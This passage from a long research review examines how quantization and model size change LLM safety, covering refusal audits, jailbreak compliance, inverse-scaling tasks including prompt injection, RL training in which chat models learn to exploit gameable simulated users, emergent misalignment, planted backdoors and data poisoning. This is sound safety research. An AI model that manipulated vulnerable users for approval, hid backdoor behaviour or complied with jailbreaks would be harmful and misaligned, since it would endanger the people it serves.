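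The way Kadadekar counted refusals is a bigger worry. The changes in the table are larger than any the judge model found for the same formats, so they appear to come from matching stock phrases. Phrase matching misses reworded refusals, and Kadadekar found that builds with falling refusal rates also began their refusals in more varied ways. For one Mistral-7B build, the phrase count and the judge differed by 65 points.

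The judge's labels still show changes of up to 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, so the biggest falls appear in both counts. The smaller ones are less certain. By the judge's count, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the Llama-3.2-1B build at that level would miss the 10-point cutoff. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that relabelling by Claude Sonnet 4 changed none of the classifications.

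Ordinary GGUF builds did much better. From Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, no refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points, as scored by the judge.

Kadadekar also built a screen based on changes in how refusals are worded. It flagged all nine builds, and a tenth just outside the definition, for full safety testing and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized builds. The screen's weights and cutoffs come from the same 45 builds, so it may do worse on others.

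### Simpson's paradox

The shortcut would make sense if quality and safety rose and fell together. Testing this with a single correlation across all the builds can be misleading, as these invented scores for three builds of each of two models show.

| | Quality | Harmful requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, 8 bits | 80 | 90% |
| Model A, 5 bits | 78 | 92% |
| Model A, 4 bits | 76 | 94% |
| Model B, 8 bits | 60 | 50% |
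| Model B, 5 bits | 58 | 52% |
| Model B, 4 bits | 56 | 54% |

Within each model, refusal falls as quality rises, with a correlation of −1. Across all six builds the correlation is +0.97, because model A scores higher than model B on both measures. A developer who relied on the pooled figure and picked the highest-quality build of model A would get the one that refuses least. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group reverses in the combined data.

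Kadadekar describes the audit's results as an instance of the paradox, but they fit it only loosely. The correlation between BERTScore and refusals is positive in three models and negative in the other three, so a pooled correlation of either sign would be wrong for half the models.

All 36 pairings of a quality metric with a safety metric split in this way, but as explained earlier, noise alone would split most of them. With eight or nine builds per model, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be distinguishable from zero.

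The 36 pairs also seem to count 18 combinations twice, once as raw scores and once as changes from the model's baseline. Subtracting the same baseline from all of a model's scores does not change its correlation, so the second set adds no information. The nine builds in the table are much better evidence against the shortcut than the sign splits, and Kadadekar also treats them as the decisive result.

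### Stable averages and changing answers

An average can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) ran five quantized versions of each of ten models, one at 8 bits and four at 4 bits, on 13 tests of social bias. One test asks questions that the given text doesn't settle, so an unbiased model should answer that it can't tell.

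When the average bias score did not change significantly, 13 to 14% of answers on two multiple-choice tests still switched between biased and unbiased, as did 21% on a test of conversations. The 21% may be too high, because a judge model labelled the conversations, and on two similar tests it reported many changes that people did not confirm. The multiple-choice figures don't depend on a judge.

The answers that changed were mostly ones where the original model had spread its probability widely over the options. Of these answers, 10 to 21% changed, compared with under 2% of confident answers on most tests. Hua and colleagues also trained a model to be less certain before they quantized it, and more of its answers then changed. This fits the idea that some prompts are close to a boundary between answers, where a small disturbance can push the result either way.

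After correction for multiple tests, 11.4% of the average scores had changed significantly, and these improved about as often as they worsened. The share was about 2% for the 8-bit builds and 9 to 13% for the four 4-bit methods. Between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, larger models were not consistently more stable.

Some social groups fared much worse than the average suggests. Across the quantized builds of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% while those about men rose by 7%. The largest reported gap within a single model is about half the maximum of 33 points that the paper gives, because the paper's figure combines a fall of 14.1% in a 14-billion-parameter build with a rise of 18.6% in a build of the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

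### An experiment with an 8-bit control

Audits can show that builds differ, but they can't easily show why. Kaya compared two explanations. One is that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding shifts a given model's compliance in the same direction, whether up or down. The other is that the direction depends on the particular rounding error in each build.

The experiment covered Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya registered each main test before collecting its data, though in a private repository rather than a public registry. The standard build quantizes weights to 4 bits in groups of 64, rounding each weight to its nearest available value.

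Kaya tested the models in two situations. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to test whether it would continue complying. Those tokens came from a copy of the same model with its refusals removed. In the free start, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself. The models generated all replies with greedy decoding, and a judge model assessed them.

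Rounding to 8 bits barely changes a model's general quality, so the 8-bit builds served as a control for how much the labels change without any important change in the model. Rerunning the 16-bit originals of Qwen2.5 and Llama produced token-for-token copies of 100 forced-start replies from each model, so the software added no randomness. But the 8-bit builds gave the same text as the originals for only 7 to 35% of prompts, and these differences caused the 8-bit churn mentioned earlier.

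At 4 bits, churn in the forced start roughly doubled, to between 8 and 18.5%. Higher churn doesn't necessarily mean a model became less safe. Llama's label changed on 104 prompts, 52 in each direction, so its overall rate of harmful replies stayed the same. An auditor who listed only the 52 new harmful replies would have wrongly reported serious damage.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

In the forced start, only Qwen2.5-3B shifted. Its 4-bit build continued into harmful content on 24.2% of prompts, compared with 18.0% for the original, a rise of 6.2 percentage points (interval 2.8 to 9.8).

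Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which build produced each reply, and the rise was 19.4 points by these labels. Most of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from replies that the 128-token limit cut off. The judge counted only replies that contained harmful content, whereas Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it.

The human estimate supports the direction of the shift better than its size. Kaya labelled all 101 Qwen2.5 pairs in which the judge gave the two replies different labels, but those contribute only about 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The other 15 come from a sample of 50 pairs in which the judge gave both replies the same label. Some of these pairs represent almost 16 prompts each, so a single pair can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The interval is therefore wide, from 6.0 to 33.4.

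In the free start, Llama-3.2-3B shifted the other way, complying with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Kaya first noticed this drop on a separate set of 200 prompts, where it was 14.5 points, and then confirmed it on the 400 new ones. The new prompts were a useful check because Qwen3-4B's 10-point rise on the first set shrank to 3.8 points on the second and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

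Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% instead of 9.5%, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. It treated plainly worded harmless requests as before. Its odds of complying fell by a factor of about 1.5 on the harmful jailbreaks and 1.7 on the harmless imitations. A general tendency to refuse prompts in that style would produce this pattern. The result for harmless prompts comes from an exploratory test, so it is less certain than the main one.

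The effect of 4-bit quantization reversed between models on a secondary test, SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests with no forced opening. Compliance fell by 5.0 points in Llama and rose by 3.2 in Qwen2.5 and 3.8 in Qwen3, and all three intervals exclude zero. The shifts in Llama and Qwen3 remain significant after correcting for the six comparisons in that test. The two main shifts don't show a reversal between models because they come from different tests.

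The measured effect of quantization depends on the test setup as well as the model. Llama showed no shift when Kaya made it open its replies to the same jailbreaks with "Sure, here is", so its extra caution seems to affect how it chooses to open a reply. Qwen2.5 showed no significant shift when it chose its own opening. Two auditors using different setups could therefore test the same build correctly and still disagree about whether quantization had affected it.

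### Shuffled, random, mirrored and scaled errors

To distinguish between the two explanations, Kaya isolated the rounding error E in each 4-bit build and added altered versions of it to the original 16-bit weights W. The shuffled versions reorder the errors within each group of 64 weights. The Gaussian versions replace the errors with random noise of the same overall size in each row of weights. The mirrored version is W − E, and the scaled versions are W + ½E and W + 2E.

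If a model tends to shift in one direction whatever the error, all these versions should shift it that way. If the shift depends on the particular error, the shuffled and Gaussian versions should give shifts scattered around zero, and the mirrored version should reverse the original shift. The table gives changes in harmful replies or compliance, in points.

| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
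|---|---|---|
| 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + E | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Mirrored, W − E | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half, W + ½E | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double, W + 2E | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Adding the real error to the 16-bit weights reproduced both shifts, which rules out the low-precision arithmetic as the cause. The six shuffled and Gaussian versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 for Llama, and both intervals include zero. In both models, the mirrored error gave an estimate with the opposite sign to the real error's. Neither mirrored estimate is significant alone, but each differs clearly from the estimate for the real error.

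In the scaled versions, the shift changes steadily as the multiple of E goes from −1 to 2, rising by about 4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen2.5 and falling by about 7.2 in Llama. Such a steady trend would be unlikely if the result depended on luck with a few prompts. It is also close to the straight line that the first-order argument predicts. For Llama, the curvature estimated earlier from the mirrored error would imply a fall of about 27 points at double the error, but the observed fall was 17.8, so that curvature may be mostly noise.

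These results show that the direction of the change depends on the particular error, but not that rounding errors as a class differ from random ones. The shifts from the six random versions of Llama's error have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real build's shift of −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average. Kaya reports an interval of −12.3 to −5.9 for the difference between real and random errors, but this covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. A larger sample of random errors might well include one that shifts Llama as much as the real error did.

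Llama may also have a slight tendency to comply less when quantized, whatever the particular error. All three shuffled errors lowered its compliance, by 4.8 points on average, while the Gaussian errors raised it by 2.5. With three versions of each, this difference could be chance, or shuffling could preserve something that matters, such as the average error in each group of 64 weights. Subtracting that average before shuffling would test this. MXFP4, a different 4-bit format, lowered Llama's compliance by 16 points although its error points in a nearly unrelated direction, which also hints at such a tendency. The evidence that the effect depends on the particular error is clearer in Qwen2.5.

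### Predicting which builds will shift

Neither the number of bits nor the loss of general quality predicted which builds would shift. Llama lost the least quality of the three models. At half the rounding error, its quality had hardly changed, but its jailbreak compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points. MXFP4 reduced Qwen2.5's quality more than any other valid build did, but did not change its forced-start behaviour.

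The quantization method affected the results, but not consistently. AWQ raised Qwen2.5's compliance by 4.8 points, close to the standard build, and Llama's by only 1.0. GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points. Q4_K_M, the GGUF level that also did well in Kadadekar's audit, did not change either model's compliance significantly, but it did change the labels of 15.8% of prompts for Qwen2.5 and 11.5% for Llama.

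Examining the models' internal activations did not help much either. Earlier work found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. In both of Kaya's models, the real error moved the activations along this direction as expected, and the mirrored error moved them the other way. But the activations also moved similarly in several builds whose behaviour had not changed. Kadadekar likewise found that the refusal direction stayed nearly the same in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

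### What three small models cannot show

Kaya ran the full set of altered errors only where a shift had already appeared, so the experiment doesn't show how common such shifts are. Qwen3-4B shifted little in the forced start, where its mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian versions all stayed within 1.1 points of the original. A model that refuses firmly may have too few prompts near the boundary for an error of this size to matter.

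All three models in the experiment have 3 to 4 billion parameters, and two come from the same developer. The other audits went only up to about 7 billion parameters (Kadadekar) and 14 billion (Hua and colleagues), so these results don't show whether 4-bit builds of much larger models shift less, or whether their shifts also depend on the particular rounding error. The experiment also didn't test builds that developers train to tolerate rounding. It used greedy decoding, but most people use models at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the same 16-bit model disagreed on 15 to 19% of the forced-start prompts.

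### How far this explains the disagreement

Kaya's results would explain much of the conflict between audits. If the direction of a shift depends on the particular error, then audits of different builds of the same model can disagree, and no method should be the safest everywhere, as Kharinaev and colleagues found. A new calibration sample gives GPTQ a new error, which would account for the variation that Hong and colleagues saw between builds that were otherwise alike. The bias tests, where effects centre on zero, also fit this explanation. The audits mostly agree that 8-bit builds stay close to their originals, which fits too, because 8-bit rounding errors are much smaller.

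Errors with no preferred direction don't easily explain Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds. Such errors should help about as often as they hurt, but nine of the eleven builds became less safe. Their drops in safety are also far larger than anything in Kaya's experiment. Both studies tested Llama-3.2-3B with GPTQ. Kadadekar found that quantization cut the model's refusals by 20.9 points, whereas Kaya found that the quantized model complied with fewer jailbreaks.

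Part of the conflict may come from the prompts. A model that refuses nearly every plain harmful request has almost no room to refuse more, so even random errors would mostly lower its refusal rate. In Kaya's test, the original Llama complied with 45% of the jailbreaks, so its refusal rate had room to rise or fall. This difference in room would explain why most of Kadadekar's builds moved the same way, but not why some moved by more than 50 points.

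Software is another possible explanation. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in two others. If the 16-bit baselines ran in the first program, a difference in how the programs format prompts would look like an effect of quantization. That effect could be large, since Hua and colleagues cite evidence that leaving out a model's usual chat format works as a jailbreak. It might also explain why rounding appeared to improve a model's text by 8 points. Kaya guarded against this problem by sending identical tokens to both programs in the study and comparing each GGUF build with a 16-bit copy run in the same program. The two programs' 16-bit results differed by at most 2.5 points.

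Running Kadadekar's 16-bit originals in the same software as the AWQ and GPTQ builds, with identical tokens, would show how much of the fall comes from differences in software. If large falls remained, someone could make a dozen GPTQ builds of one model, each from a different calibration sample. Shifts scattered around zero would support Kaya's explanation, while falls in nearly all the builds would mean that the method itself pushes models towards compliance.

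## Comparisons of models of different sizes

Developers can prune or quantize a finished model, but they have to train a larger one separately. The models in a size comparison therefore often differ in training data, learning rate or safety training as well as in size. Any of these differences could produce a trend that looks like an effect of size.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models do better at most tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The organizers tested each entry on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and kept some of the models private so that entrants couldn't tailor tasks to those models' quirks. Eleven of the 99 entries won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a larger prize.

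The tasks were easy for people. Hired workers agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the examples they checked. McKenzie and colleagues propose four reasons why larger models did worse:

- **Strong priors (four tasks).** Larger models rely more on text they have memorized and less on the prompt. In one task, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model has to use the new value.
- **Imitation (one task).** Larger models copy common mistakes in reasoning from their training text.
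- **Distractor tasks (four tasks).** The prompt resembles an easier task. One entry added "not" to ordinary quiz questions, which tempts a model to answer the original question.
- **Misleading examples (two tasks).** The prompt contains solved examples that are correct but suggest the wrong rule. In one entry, every bet with good odds also pays off, so a model may learn to judge bets by how they turned out.

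*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) then tested Google's PaLM models, which had 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on the eleven tasks. The largest took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell with size and then recovered, which is called U-shaped scaling. Performance improved with size on one task and still got worse on four.

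The recoveries were often partial, and on several of the six tasks the 540-billion-parameter model did no better than the smallest one. Size was also not the only difference between these two models, since the smallest was trained on 40 billion tokens, whereas the published compute figures imply about 780 billion for the largest. With only four sizes, each U shape depends heavily on one or two models.

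Performance can also improve with model size at first and then get worse. McKenzie and colleagues report this pattern on the Prompt Injection task, in which the model must ignore any instructions in the text that follows, and that text contains one.

### Distractor tasks

Wei and colleagues suggest that a U shape appears when a prompt contains both a true task and a distractor. In one contest entry, Resisting Correction, the true task is to repeat a sentence exactly, and the distractor is to write normal English. For example, the model is asked to repeat "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions", and has to choose between "prios" and "priors" when it reaches the misspelled word.

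In this account, small models can do neither task and guess. Medium-sized models have learned the distractor, so they do worse than chance, while the largest models recognize what the prompt is asking for. Let t be the probability that a model does the true task, and d the probability that it does the distractor when it fails to do the true one. If it otherwise guesses between two options, its accuracy is

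t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2.

| Model (invented values) | t | d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.1 | 0.8 | 19% |
| Large | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90.5% |

The distractor skill never declines in this example. Accuracy recovers because the large model seldom falls back on it.

Wei and colleagues call the idea speculative and did not test it directly. It also doesn't quite fit Resisting Correction, where McKenzie and colleagues found that small models usually copied the word correctly instead of guessing. A version in which copying and correcting grow stronger at different model sizes would fit better. Prompting results provide some indirect support. When the prompt included one solved example, which shows the model which task is meant, the trends became U-shaped or flat on all four tasks where larger models had still been doing worse.

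These results are now mainly of historical interest. The newest model in the contest data is GPT-4, which in one published example still corrected a spelling mistake it should have copied. Most of the tasks need only elementary reasoning, and current models can reason before they answer. PaLM models of every size reached nearly 100% accuracy on a simple logic task when the prompt included one example with written-out reasoning. Current models therefore probably solve most of the eleven tasks, but this is a guess until someone reruns them. The guess is least certain for Prompt Injection, because Wei and colleagues left it out of their reasoning test.

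### Learning to exploit simulated users

The experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues is closer to present concerns, although its models are also outdated. They trained eleven chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in three environments:

- In Therapy Talk, the model is a therapy chatbot for people with an existing problem, such as heavy drinking. Its notes on each person say whether they are easily influenced.
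- In Action Advice, the model is a general chatbot, and the user is considering a harmful habit for the first time. One user, an aspiring fashion model, asks about taking up smoking to stay thin. Only the way users write shows how much they want approval.
- In Political QA, users ask about politics, and some are firmly committed to an ideology.

Half of the users in each environment were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that told them what they wanted to hear. Llama-3.1-8B played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. For every prompt, the model in training wrote five replies, and the algorithm reinforced those that scored better than the others.

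A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how strongly each reply encouraged the harmful behaviour or endorsed the user's politics. Eshuijs and colleagues measured exploitation as the difference between these ratings for gameable and other users, and used its highest value during training. The table shows rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, between exploitation and four properties of the original models. A positive number means that models ranking higher on a property tended to show more exploitation. Higher benchmark scores are meant to indicate a safer model.

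| Property | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Sycophancy benchmark | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Discrimination benchmark | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |

The opposite effects of size in Therapy Talk and Action Advice are fairly solid, since both correlations stay strong when any one model is left out. The Political QA result is much weaker. With one model left out, its correlation with size ranges from 0.12 to 0.56. (All of these values are below the full figure of 0.72, which is odd, because leaving out a model should sometimes strengthen a correlation.)

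The overall trend also has exceptions. In Therapy Talk, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model showed no exploitation for the first half of training. It then changed quickly and ended up exploiting users more than the two smaller Qwen models.

### Why size helped in one environment and hurt in another

Therapy Talk and Action Advice are similar tasks, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step to make it more like Therapy Talk. They first told the model it was a therapist. This alone removed the positive correlation between size and exploitation. They then added notes describing some users as vulnerable, which moved the correlation slightly further in the same direction, but the results varied a lot. Finally, they gave the messages from both kinds of users the same style, so that only the notes distinguished the users. The correlation then came close to the one in Therapy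 Talk.

Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings, such as a therapist's role or a note about vulnerability, but are also better at detecting and exploiting a user's wish for approval. The results fit this conclusion, but the experiment added each change to the previous ones, so it doesn't show what would happen if the style cue were removed while the model still had the role of a general chatbot.

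How strongly harm was linked to reward may also help explain the results. Among replies to gameable users, the harm rating alone accounted for 65% of the variation in reward in Political QA, 29% in Action Advice and 5% in Therapy Talk. Models could also earn higher rewards harmlessly, for instance by asking the user questions. If larger models are better at finding whatever raises the reward, they would become more harmful where harm raises it and less harmful where other strategies work. Eshuijs and colleagues warn against reading too much into these percentages, because they depend on the replies the models happened to write. Larger models may have written mostly safe replies in Therapy Talk for some other reason.

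Safety training matters as well. Eshuijs and colleagues put two 7-billion-parameter base models, without chat or safety training, into Therapy Talk. Both exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. Size alone therefore gives no protection. Safety training may help by making harmful replies rare, since the algorithm can reinforce only replies the model produces. Size may still affect how well safety training holds, since the smallest chat models had been through it too and still exploited users.

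The researchers also checked whether seven existing safety benchmarks could predict which models would become exploitative, and most could not. The sycophancy benchmark, which measures how readily a model adopts a user's stated opinion, was a good predictor in Action Advice but not in Therapy Talk. It may have worked partly because larger models are often more sycophantic. The discrimination benchmark correlated significantly with exploitative behavior in two environments, but in opposite directions. The signs of its correlations match those of model size in all three environments, so it may only be a proxy for size.

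Testing the models before training didn't predict their later behavior either. The 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models all started with no measurable exploitation in Therapy Talk, but their levels of exploitation differed widely after training.

### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Size can also affect what a model learns from a small amount of bad data. A model fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this in GPT-4o and twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters.

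One copy of each model was trained on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the writer would do after a betrayal. A judge scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The gap between the two copies' scores shows the effect of the insecure code, because any harm from fine-tuning in general should affect both. The table gives this gap for two training runs of seven models, and an asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

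| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.06 | +4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | +1.34* | +2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | +1.02 | +1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | +0.11* | +0.35* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | +0.99* | +2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | +0.33* | −0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46* | −0.48* |

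Across all thirteen models, the gap grew with size (r = 0.67, p = 0.012). The correlation depends mostly on the largest models. GPT-4o, which has 200 billion parameters by an outside estimate, had a gap of 2.38. Among the nine models below 200 billion parameters, the correlation calculated from the published gaps is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance.

GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite effect, as the copy trained on insecure code scored as better aligned, but neither run was significant, so this isn't good evidence of a reversal. One Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct run gave a significant result in the same direction as GPT-OSS-20B, but the other run gave the opposite result, and one such significant result in 23 runs is unsurprising.

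Models of the same size differed a great deal. DeepSeek-V3.1 had about twice the average gap of its base version. Among the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, however, the chat version was less affected, with an average gap near zero compared with 1.5 for the base model. How to measure size is also debatable, because Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the parameters in mixture-of-experts models, but Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion per token, fewer than either 70-billion-parameter Llama.

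The amount of training also affects the gap. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding task but showed no significant misalignment, so a comparison at that point would have missed the large gap that appeared later. For GPT-4o, reducing the learning rate to 3% of the default cut the gap from 2.38 to 0.56 while preserving almost all task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each open model, using rules based on earlier experience. If the larger models were trained further past the point of learning the task as a result, part of the apparent effect of size would come from the training recipe.

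A second experiment makes it more plausible that size has a real effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve models on reckless medical advice, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. All twelve became misaligned, so the trend did not arise because only a few large models were affected. Differences in model family and learning rate could still contribute. A more convincing experiment would train several sizes from one family at a range of learning rates and compare them when they had learned the task equally well.

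### Reported directions for different risks

Canale collected published findings on how different risks change with model size. The table summarizes the main ones.

| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | They need fewer examples in prompts that use many examples to wear down refusals | Testers found chat models harder to break as size rose from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters |
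| Data poisoning | They are more susceptible, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters | – |
| Sycophancy | They agree more often with the user's stated view | – |
| Truthfulness | The largest models without chat training repeated the most falsehoods | Their stated confidence matches their accuracy better |
| Deception and backdoors | Planted backdoors survive safety training more often | Less deception escaped a lie detector, 14% at 405 billion parameters against 34% at 1 billion |
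| Reward hacking | More capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards | Larger reward models are harder to over-optimize |

Some results show no change with size. One study found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most comparisons cover only two to five sizes, and several of the "worse" findings concern abilities that could enable harm, such as learning from examples in the prompt. The table is therefore stronger evidence that risks don't all follow the same trend than it is of how any one risk changes with size.

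### How common a failure is and how hard it is to correct

Canale also measured how the effort needed to correct a risk changes with model size. The first measurement used public data on small text classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. The compute needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, so it grew more slowly than model size.

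However, the number of training rounds in that data varied with model size, from 60 for the smallest classifier to 5 for the largest, which probably made the small ones seem to need more compute to protect. The four smallest had the same number of rounds, but four sizes are too few for a clear answer. Their exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

In a second study, Canale applied the same corrective training to seven Qwen2.5 base models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and registered the method and decision rule in advance. Each model answered two-choice questions and was then trained on corrected answers until its failure rate reached a target. A correction counted only if the model's general knowledge score stayed within two points of its starting value.

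| Risk | Failure rate before correction, smallest to largest | Exponent of the compute needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Fell from 53% to 12% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as power-seeking | Stayed between 37% and 48% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's view | Rose from 61% to 96% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

The intervals are wider than usual because they allow for several tests. An exponent below 1 means that the compute needed for correction grows more slowly than the model. The largest model here has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, so with an exponent of 0.48, correcting its stated dispositions would take about 11 times the compute (144^0.48 ≈ 10.9). It would need only about a thirteenth as many training examples, but each example takes more compute to process in a larger model.

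Canale could not determine whether the exponent for sycophancy was above or below 1, even after two more runs of the largest model lowered the estimate to 0.83. The results still show that a failure can become much more common with size without becoming much harder to correct. Sycophancy gets worse with size when measured by failure rate, but changes little or improves slightly when measured by the number of training examples needed to correct it.

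The opposite mistake is possible for false answers, because larger models started closer to the 10% target and so had less to correct. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with both measured by the same simplified rule. Much of the apparent ease of correcting large models therefore came from their better starting point. This check hardly changed the result for stated dispositions.

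The averages also reflect the smaller models more than the larger ones. When the fit included only models with at least 7 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for dispositions. A curved fit gave exponents close to 1 for both at 72 billion parameters, although with wide intervals. This rise in the exponent with model size is consistent with Canale's sum of power laws.

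Canale repeated the tests for false answers and dispositions on five Qwen3 models. Both exponents were again below 1, at −0.53 and 0.30, but the second depended on the smallest model, which lost too much general knowledge to meet the target. Excluding that model raised the second exponent to 0.85, with an interval that included 1. The models within each family also differ in depth, width and training settings, so using one corrective recipe removes only some of the confounding.

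A last test used a planted backdoor, which made models give a fixed hostile reply whenever a trigger appeared. In this test, whether the defender knew the trigger mattered far more than model size. Corrective training that included the trigger removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples at all five sizes tested, but without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of them.

### Surveys of many models

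Large surveys cover more models, but those models differ widely in how they were trained. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models from thirteen families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and found no general relation between size and safety under attack. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family and less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families.

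The opposite directions for GPT-OSS and Gemma are weak evidence of a reversal, because GPT-OSS comes in only two sizes and the Gemma trend also rests on two models. Training clearly mattered, since the instruction-following and reasoning versions of Qwen3-Next have the same base model but differed considerably in safety.

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models and looked separately at families whose members had similar training after the initial stage. In these families, overall scores rose quickly up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. Qwen3.5, for example, scored 59.0 points at 0.8 billion parameters, 73.4 at 4 billion, and only about three points more at 27 billion.

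That overall score combines nine measures, including factual accuracy and secure coding, so the early rise may reflect general ability as much as safety. Gains on one measure can also offset losses on another in the average, since models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests (correlation magnitude 0.39).

Deniz and colleagues conclude that training after the initial stage matters more than size once a model has about 4 billion parameters. Their clearest example is distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. A model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6 for robustness to altered inputs, whereas the original model, with the same architecture and number of parameters, scored 56.9. This drop is on one measure, so it isn't directly comparable with the gains in the overall score.

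Canale summarizes a comparison of 34 locally run models, most of them general-purpose, in which safety and accuracy also did not rise and fall together on a radiology safety benchmark. The differences came mainly from how the models were set up. According to the study, this doesn't make size irrelevant, but a larger model was no substitute for reliable evidence.

### When the scoring rule reverses the trend

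The direction of a trend can depend on how researchers score the same answers. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall, such as epidemic cases. They ranked about 30 models by general capability, which tends to rise with size but also depends on training.

Many forecasting tests score only the probability a model gives that a quantity will pass a threshold. Suppose two models each give a 60% chance that weekly cases will exceed 400, and the outcome is 500. They get the same score on such a test, even if the first model puts the 90th percentile of its forecast at 2,000 cases and the second puts it at 20,000. When the outcome falls below this percentile, the usual penalty is a tenth of the distance between them, so the first model loses 150 points and the second loses 1,950. A score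 that covers the whole forecast includes this difference.

In forecasts about a simulated strategy game, more capable models did better on threshold questions (correlation +0.45) but worse when the score covered the whole forecast at the longest range (−0.42, interval −0.72 to −0.02). The two correlations came from separate questions, but the sign also changed when Merrill and colleagues calculated threshold scores from the full forecasts. The reversal came mostly from the upper end of the forecasts. More capable models detected the growth and extended it further, so their scores were much worse when it stopped.

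The trend also reversed as the forecasting range increased. For measles outbreaks in the United States between 1928 and 1962, more capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse ones 16 weeks ahead (−0.42). The measles data are useful because the researchers included every season that met basic quality standards, rather than only those with a dramatic collapse.

To test the explanation, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, along with series that grew linearly before a similar drop. More capable models did worse on the epidemics (correlation −0.62) but better on the linear series (+0.61), so a sudden fall alone doesn't cause the problem. A clearer prompt sometimes removes it. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 outbreak in the prompt changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but similar information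 made no difference for hyperinflation.

Capability depends on many things besides size, so the researchers also compared the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, each with and without the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Greater size and assistant training each made forecasts of the artificial epidemics worse, and the two effects compounded. Assistant training increased the error at least tenfold for 41% of the series at 70 billion parameters and for 63% at 405 billion. Comparing these versions separates the effect of size from that of later training better than ranking unrelated models does, but two sizes are too few to reveal a turning point between or beyond them.

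## Evaluations that test a few settings and infer the rest

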